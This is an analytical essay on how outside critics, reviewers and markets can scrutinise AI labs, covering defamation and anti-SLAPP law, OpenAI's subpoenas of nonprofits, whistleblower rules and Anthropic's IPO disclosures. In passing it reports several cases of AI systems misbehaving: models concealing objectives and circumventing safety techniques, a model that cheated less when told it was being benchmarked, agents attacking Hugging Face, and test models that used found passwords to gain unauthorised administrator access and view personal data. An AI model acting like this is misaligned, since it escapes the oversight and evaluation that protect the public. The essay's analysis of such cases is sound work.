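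It is easy to justify keeping a prompt secret if it gets a model to help with a bioweapon. But the public could be told that such a prompt exists without being shown it, so secrecy about its existence is harder to justify. A better agreement would let testers say how many of them had succeeded, how long it took and whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

### Publishing criticism

A critic who publishes an accusation also risks being sued for defamation. US law gives her strong protection. A company as prominent as OpenAI would normally have to prove that she published a false statement of fact and either knew it was false or had serious doubts about it. Opinions based on facts she has disclosed are generally safe. English law protects her less, because she would usually have to prove that her claim was true or that she reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest.

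Even a hopeless lawsuit can hurt a critic who has to pay for her own defence. Most US states therefore have laws to protect people from strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which are suits meant to silence them. In California, a defendant can ask the judge to throw out such a case early. The request normally pauses discovery, so neither side has to hand over documents in the meantime. If the judge grants it, the defendant can recover her lawyers' fees. There is no equivalent federal law.

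A critic's legal protection can depend on where a company sues. In 2023, the social network X sued two nonprofits that had published critical research about it. X has since become part of the same company as Musk's AI lab xAI. It accused the Center for Countering Digital Hate of breaking its terms of service and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A federal judge in California dismissed that case in March 2024, relying partly on the state's anti-SLAPP law, and wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X sued the other group, Media Matters, in Texas, where federal courts don't apply the state's anti-SLAPP law, and that case went ahead. Media Matters laid off staff in May 2024, and its president said it was under legal attack on several fronts.

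### OpenAI's subpoenas

Anti-SLAPP laws don't help much if the company never sues its critics. In 2025, OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who by then owned a rival lab. As part of that case, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

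*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one on Encode, a nonprofit that supported the California safety law SB 53, and one on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes how, on 19 August, a man knocked on the door of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, to serve him with legal documents.

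The groups said OpenAI wanted their private communications about SB 53 and information about their contacts and funders, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Johnston said his subpoena was nearly identical to Encode's and asked for communications with journalists and lawmakers. People outside the groups had at first thought OpenAI was asking only about supposed links to Musk or to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*.

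Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine. The Decoder reports that he said Encode had sided with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to look for any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, and that it had not opposed SB 53 but had only submitted comments on aligning it with other standards.

Kwon's explanation justifies some of the demands better than others. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring, so OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was funding the group. It is much harder to see why answering that question would require Encode's private messages about a state safety bill.

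The case for the Midas Project subpoena was weaker. Kwon argued that the group had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued. According to Futurism, Johnston replied that he had founded it 19 months earlier, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have said so if OpenAI had asked. That puts the founding in March 2024, weeks after Musk's first lawsuit, so Kwon was roughly right about the timing. But many AI watchdogs started in those years, and this one publicly criticised Musk's own lab in 2025 for missing a safety deadline.

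Weeks later, Johnston said that insurance brokers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news coverage of the subpoena. A group without insurance has to pay its own lawyers if someone sues it. This harm does not depend on whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. The subpoena didn't silence the group, which accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 in February 2026.

Answering a broad subpoena is expensive even for a group with nothing to hide. Suppose 6,000 of its emails might be covered. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour and checks 50 emails an hour would need 120 hours to review them, at a cost of $48,000. If a judge limited the demand to messages about Musk, and only 300 emails mentioned him, the review would cost $2,400.

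Judges can limit what a company demands from its critics in a subpoena. Federal rules require the sender to avoid placing an undue burden on the recipient, and a judge can make a sender who ignores this pay the recipient's legal fees. Federal courts in California have also allowed advocacy groups to withhold internal campaign messages if disclosing them would discourage people from taking part. But a group needs a lawyer to use either protection, and a one-person nonprofit may not have one. Congress could require companies to get a judge's permission before they subpoena critics who aren't part of a case, and to pay the cost of finding the documents. A shared legal defence fund would help sooner because it wouldn't need a new law.

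### Working under contract

A reviewer with a contract has permission to test the lab's models but must also keep information confidential. The lab can require redactions in a published report, and the contract may also limit whom she can talk to and when. Raji and colleagues report that HireVue, a hiring-software company, made people sign a non-disclosure agreement even to read the results of its audit.

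An evaluator may also be liable for leaks. If a thief steals a lab's secrets from a small evaluator, the lab's losses could exceed everything the evaluator owns. A contract could cap the evaluator's liability at an amount it can insure, with no cap for deliberate leaks. Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards could set limits on auditors' liability. An auditor who sold a company's information to competitors or ignored security rules could lose her credentials.

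The hardest case is a reviewer who finds a serious danger and isn't allowed to publish it. Suppose she discovers, three days before a release, that rewording a question gets the model to help with a biological weapon, and the lab decides to release it anyway. Publishing the details might help someone use the technique, so her best option is to tell a government body that can pressure the lab.

US law only partly protects outside critics of AI labs. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The SEC's rule against obstructing whistleblowers covers only reports of possible securities violations. Neither clearly helps a critic who wants to warn about a release that is dangerous but legal. California's SB 53 lets the public report critical safety incidents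 to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a weak safeguard that nobody has exploited probably doesn't count as an incident. The law's protection against retaliation covers only certain employees of the lab.

A court might refuse to enforce a contract that hid a grave danger, but the reviewer would find out only after breaking it. The proposed amendment to the US defence bill would protect contractors too, but it is unclear whether an outside evaluator's employees would count as the lab's contractors.

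The reviewer would be better protected in the EU, as long as the danger involved a breach of EU law. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who work for a company's contractors, and it generally shields them from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary.

Reviewers in some other fields are required to report serious problems. If an auditor finds that a US-listed company has probably committed a serious illegal act and its managers don't deal with it, she must tell the board. The board has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must report to the SEC, and the law protects her from private lawsuits over what she reports. Accredited auditors who inspect foreign food suppliers for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must immediately notify the agency of any condition that could cause a serious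 risk to public health. According to Raji and colleagues, the FDA can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if she certifies a supplier that is later linked to an outbreak, or refuses to let the agency see her records.

The food rule is the better model for AI because it applies to dangers even when no one has broken the law. A duty to report would also protect reviewers better than a right to report, because a lab could not avoid a report by choosing a more discreet reviewer if every reviewer had to report serious dangers. Labs might respond by showing reviewers less, so the duty would work best alongside a legal right of access. The duty should cover only serious and specific dangers, so that reviewers can still discuss ordinary flaws with a lab in private.

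### Which protections exist

| Protection for outside critics | Where it exists |
|---|---|
| Strong defences against defamation claims by prominent companies | US law |
| Early dismissal of lawsuits meant to silence critics | Law in most US states, but not federal law |
| Limits on excessive demands for documents | US law, for those who can pay a lawyer |
| No criminal charges for good-faith security research | Justice Department policy, which may not cover all AI research |
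| No lawsuit for testing a model's safety without permission | Promises by some companies, often with narrow limits |
| A right to publish findings from inside a lab | Some evaluators' contracts, subject to redaction |
| Freedom to report suspected lawbreaking despite a confidentiality agreement | Partly in US and EU law |
| An independent appeal when a lab suspends a researcher's account | Nowhere |
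| A clear right for contracted AI reviewers to report a grave danger that breaks no law | Nowhere |

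## Where does the comparison with corporate fraud fail?

Stronger legal protection would help critics publish what they know about an AI lab, but many of the questions they care about can't be answered from any existing record. Corporate fraud leaves contracts, invoices and bank balances. There are often no comparable records for a lab's most important safety claims. AI also differs from finance in other ways, a few of which help critics.

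### Accounts get settled, forecasts may not

The *Financial Times* and Wirecard disagreed for years about the company's accounts, but a bank could settle the dispute by confirming whether it held the €1.9 billion. When Anthropic writes that expected harm from misalignment is low, no outside party has a record that could settle whether that is true.

Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose optimists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 each year, and pessimists put it at 1 in 100. The optimists would then expect a 99% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the pessimists 90%. If those ten years pass safely, someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should now give the optimists only a 52% chance of being right. Evidence this weak makes outside scrutiny of AI labs much harder than fraud detection.

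Dyck and colleagues left honest but mistaken forecasts out of their sample of corporate frauds, so their findings are a poor guide to who would notice a badly reasoned forecast by an AI lab.

The comparison holds much better for promises and facts. Anyone could check the date and see that xAI had missed its deadline for a safety framework. An investigator could check Anthropic's logs to see whether its bioweapon filters were running, just as they could check a bank statement to see whether the money is there, although outsiders may need the lab's permission to see the logs.

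Critics can still check the facts a forecast rests on. US courts do something similar. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about opinions in a company's share-offering documents, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But the Court also said a company can mislead investors by leaving out important facts about how it formed the opinion.

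Critics can likewise ask whether the lab's own experts agreed with a "low" risk rating, and whether the tests could have given a different answer. METR asked questions like these about Anthropic's staff survey. It accepted the conclusion but found the argument for it weak. This kind of review can expose a careless forecast, but it can't show that a forecast is right.

### Sometimes no insider knows

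Few frauds happen without several employees knowing, which is why rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers can work. But a lab's staff may be wrong about their own model in good faith, and these measures can't reveal a problem that no employee knows about. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its models had got better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company added that its ability to measure how well aligned the models are "may decline as a result".

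Products have behaved differently under test before. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where one car emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Reviewers can similarly study records of a model's ordinary work, if the lab lets them.

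Volkswagen's engineers had installed the software that detected emissions tests, so some people inside the company knew about it. When peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated less after a line of text told it that it was in a benchmark, nothing suggested that anyone at Anthropic had planned the difference. A model could learn to behave differently in tests during training, in which case no one would have a secret to reveal.

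Insiders often know that a safeguard is weak, even when they can't say what the model would do without it. Two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Whistleblowers are still useful in such cases, though they can tell outsiders more about the lab's precautions than about the danger itself.

### Labs on the stock market

Short sellers can make a lot of money by being right about a company, while a critic who is right about a lab's safety claims usually gets some attention and perhaps a grant. Until 2026, hardly anyone could bet directly against Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, because their shares didn't trade on a stock exchange. Two of the three companies are now publicly traded, one of them through a parent company.

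| Lab | Whose shares trade | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, its parent | Listed for many years |
| Meta's AI labs | Meta | Listed for many years |
| xAI | SpaceX, its parent | Listed since June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | None | Filed confidentially, not yet listed |

Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing with the SEC on 26 October. Its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That was the largest IPO in history, ahead of SpaceX's, which raised $75 billion in June. OpenAI submitted preliminary paperwork the same month, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). But *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't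 go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment before going public.

Investors who buy shares in an IPO can sue over a false or misleading statement in the prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They could also sue over a later system card or risk report that misled them about something important, but they would have to show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also now protects Anthropic's employees if they report suspected fraud on shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress.

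A lab that concealed a gap in its safeguards could face a lawsuit like the one shareholders brought against Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2018, Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, and it kept quiet. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug seven months later, and Alphabet's shares fell. Shareholders sued, partly because Alphabet had told them during those seven months that its risks hadn't materially changed. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024 while denying wrongdoing.

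Traders are already betting against Anthropic, but apparently not because they doubt its safety claims. FitzGerald (2026), in *The "Jensen Effect"*, connects the bets to Jensen Huang's return to the chip company Nvidia. An Investing.com headline, *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*, links the bets to the end of the period in which early shareholders may not sell. They could then sell many shares and push the price down.

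A short seller would also need the truth to lower the company's value, but with AI the truth may raise it. METR found that Anthropic's public statement about how much AI had sped up its research left out how close the company's private estimate was to a doubling. Many investors would welcome news that a company was developing its product faster than they had thought, so a trader who discovered this and bet on a fall might well have lost money.

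The people with the best information about a lab can't profit from what they know. Insider-trading law bars METR's evaluators from trading on what they learn in confidence at Anthropic, and an evaluator who profited from a lab's troubles would have a serious conflict of interest. Short sellers can trade, but they have to work from public documents and the released models. Even if they found that a Google DeepMind safety report was misleading, the news might hardly move Alphabet's shares, because Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising.

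### Harm that a share price leaves out

Even a perfectly informed stock market would not price all the harm a lab might cause. Suppose a lab is worth $2 trillion, and releasing a model without further testing would add $30 billion to that. The early release also brings a 1% chance of an accident that bankrupts the lab and costs everyone else $5 trillion. Shareholders can't lose more than the $2 trillion, so their expected loss is $20 billion. The share price should therefore rise by $10 billion, even though everyone else's expected loss is $50 billion.

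Anthropic came close to acknowledging this gap when it warned in a filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reports. Victims would bear any losses that the company and its insurers could not pay for.

The best reply is that harm to outsiders often costs shareholders money too. Investors sued after Sotheby's fixed prices at its customers' expense and after Google+ exposed its users' data. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers turn part of the public's loss into the company's. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies also has reason to worry about the harm one of them might do to the rest. Markets can therefore punish a lab for an accident that it survives and has to pay for, but they are least useful for the disasters that worry AI critics most.

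Anthropic's legal form only partly makes up for this. The company is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People harmed by a model can't sue on this ground, and a campaign group would need a wealthy shareholder as an ally.

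Shareholders would also struggle to replace Anthropic's leaders. After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share.

### Catching the problem too late

Most fraud research is about finding misconduct that has already done damage. Investors may lose money for a year or more before anyone exposes a fraud. A settlement can return some of that money, but it could not undo a harm such as the release of a pathogen.

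A low detection rate is also more tolerable in finance. Dyck and colleagues estimate that two in three frauds go undetected, which is expensive, but the economy still functions. It would be alarming if failures in safeguards against mass-casualty weapons went undetected at the same rate.

Labs also change their products quickly, whereas a company's accounts for 2001 stay the same while an auditor reads them. METR spent eleven weeks studying the pace of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic went from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in about two months. A thorough review of a model can easily come out after the model's successor.

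Small accidents may give critics a chance to act before a large one. For example, OpenAI improved its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can press labs to report such incidents, then check whether the fixes work. But if a model conceals its abilities, there might be no warning.

Publication normally ends a fraud, but it can make an AI danger worse. Readers who learn from a newspaper how a company invented its customers become more suspicious, but if the newspaper printed a prompt for getting weapon instructions out of a model, it would be handing out the instructions. If critics publish only the existence of a flaw, readers can't repeat the test, and a lab that dislikes the finding can dispute it without anyone being able to judge who is right.

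### Too few people who can judge

Thousands of accountants can read a balance sheet, but only a few teams can investigate how a frontier model came to behave as it does. Many of the people qualified to join such a team have worked at a lab or hope to, and conflict-of-interest rules are of limited use when hardly anyone can replace them. Auditors also take jobs with their clients, but the accounting profession is large enough for a company to find other auditors.

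This shortage makes scrutiny harder, but it affects simpler checks less. The Midas Project needed no machine-learning expertise to compare OpenAI's framework with a system card. Stock-market listings will also bring in analysts and securities lawyers, whose job is to read company statements. They could compare what a lab tells investors with what it tells regulators, while specialists evaluate the model itself.

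AI can help critics read a lab's disclosures, but the model may be the lab's own. Mowshowitz links to charts that Claude, Anthropic's model, made from the data in Anthropic's prospectus. Relying on the lab's model is harmless for revenue figures, but less so for anything the lab might prefer readers to miss.

### Where AI is easier to check

Anyone can run experiments on a released AI model, and fraud detection has no equivalent. No journalist could have opened an account at Enron and run experiments on its books. Peralice needed only a couple of days for the benchmark experiment, and others can repeat it for the price of using the model. Readers could catch the mistake in Apple's puzzle paper because they had the puzzles too. This access gives AI critics a large advantage in checking claims about released models, but it doesn't extend to models that labs use only internally or to the logs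 of what those models do.

Labs also publish more about the dangers of their products than most companies do. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks. SpaceX's risk section took up 38 of more than 250 pages.

Some of those pages contain specific facts. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. Outsiders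 can't check that claim, but they can now hold the company to a precise statement, with legal consequences if it was misleading.

The length of a risk section is a poor measure of candour, though. Mills counts about 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. Companies warn investors about everything they can think of because a warning helps them in court, and they rarely say how likely each danger is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down to sound as much like a normal company as possible, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary engineering.

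Listing could also make labs more guarded. The State of AI, a website, argued before the filing that a frank account of the risks would help plaintiffs' lawyers, short sellers and hostile senators, while a bland one would contradict what Anthropic's own staff had said in public. Frankness is less legally dangerous than this suggests, because investors can't easily complain about a risk that the company clearly described to them. But no law obliges Anthropic to publish most of its safety research, such as a detailed blog post about a failed safeguard, and its lawyers now have a reason to read such work before it is published.

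### What happens to critics who are wrong?

A short seller who keeps her position loses money if she is wrong, and a journalist can lose her reputation. AI critics who get a fact wrong can also expect correction, either from other critics or from the lab, which has the evidence and a strong motive to correct them. Some people accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results by leaving them out of the prospectus. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, answered that it had filed 26 days after the quarter ended, too soon to prepare full statements to the required standard, and that readers could work out the results anyway.

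This sort of correction works for facts but does little for forecasts. Hubinger, for example, estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. If nobody dies, he can fairly point out that he thought survival more likely, and nobody would be left to credit him if everyone did die. A critic who makes such a forecast gets attention now and will probably never be held accountable for an error, so critics' forecasts deserve the same suspicion as the labs'.

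Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, took this side in a letter to Dario Amodei on 5 October 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *'Panic-inducing'* that Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI. Moreno cited Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He wrote that he did not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings in a product while warning that it might lead to their extinction. He also wanted Amodei to say more about how AI could defend the country.

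Moreno is right that such warnings can frighten people and are hard to test. Their source also matters, because Anthropic sells AI, and a warning that AI could overpower humanity implies that AI is extremely powerful. Strict rules might also suit a rich company better than its smaller competitors. Altman had made a similar accusation over Mythos.

But whether a warning causes panic has no bearing on whether it is true. It also isn't contradictory to sell shares in something dangerous if the seller tells buyers about the danger, as securities law requires. Investors don't seem to have panicked. Six weeks after the letter, Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price, CBS News reported. Investors may have thought the warnings exaggerated, or reasoned that a lower share price wouldn't protect anyone from extinction.

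The charge of self-interest fits some speakers better than others. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and some of Anthropic's positions have hurt the company too. According to Nolan, President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using its technology after it refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for its principles, but not that its warnings about extinction are sincere, because the dispute was over what customers may do with the models.

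Moreno thought Amodei was too alarming, and three weeks later Mowshowitz thought the prospectus was not alarming enough. Both could be right, because executives speak differently in interviews and in filings. A chief executive who tells television viewers that the danger is severe and tells investors that it is remote has misled at least one audience. Critics can discover this by comparing the statements, without waiting for a catastrophe.

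Critics could hold themselves more accountable by making forecasts that can soon be checked. Suppose a critic makes 50 predictions in a year and gives each a 30% chance of coming true. One might be that a particular lab will report another escape from a test environment by June. About 15 of the 50 should come true. If only three do, she is too alarmist, and if 30 do, she is too relaxed. Labs could publish the same kind of predictions next to their risk ratings. A good record on small incidents wouldn't prove that someone is right about extinction, which may depend on abilities that no model yet has, but a bad record would be a reason to trust that person's forecasts less.
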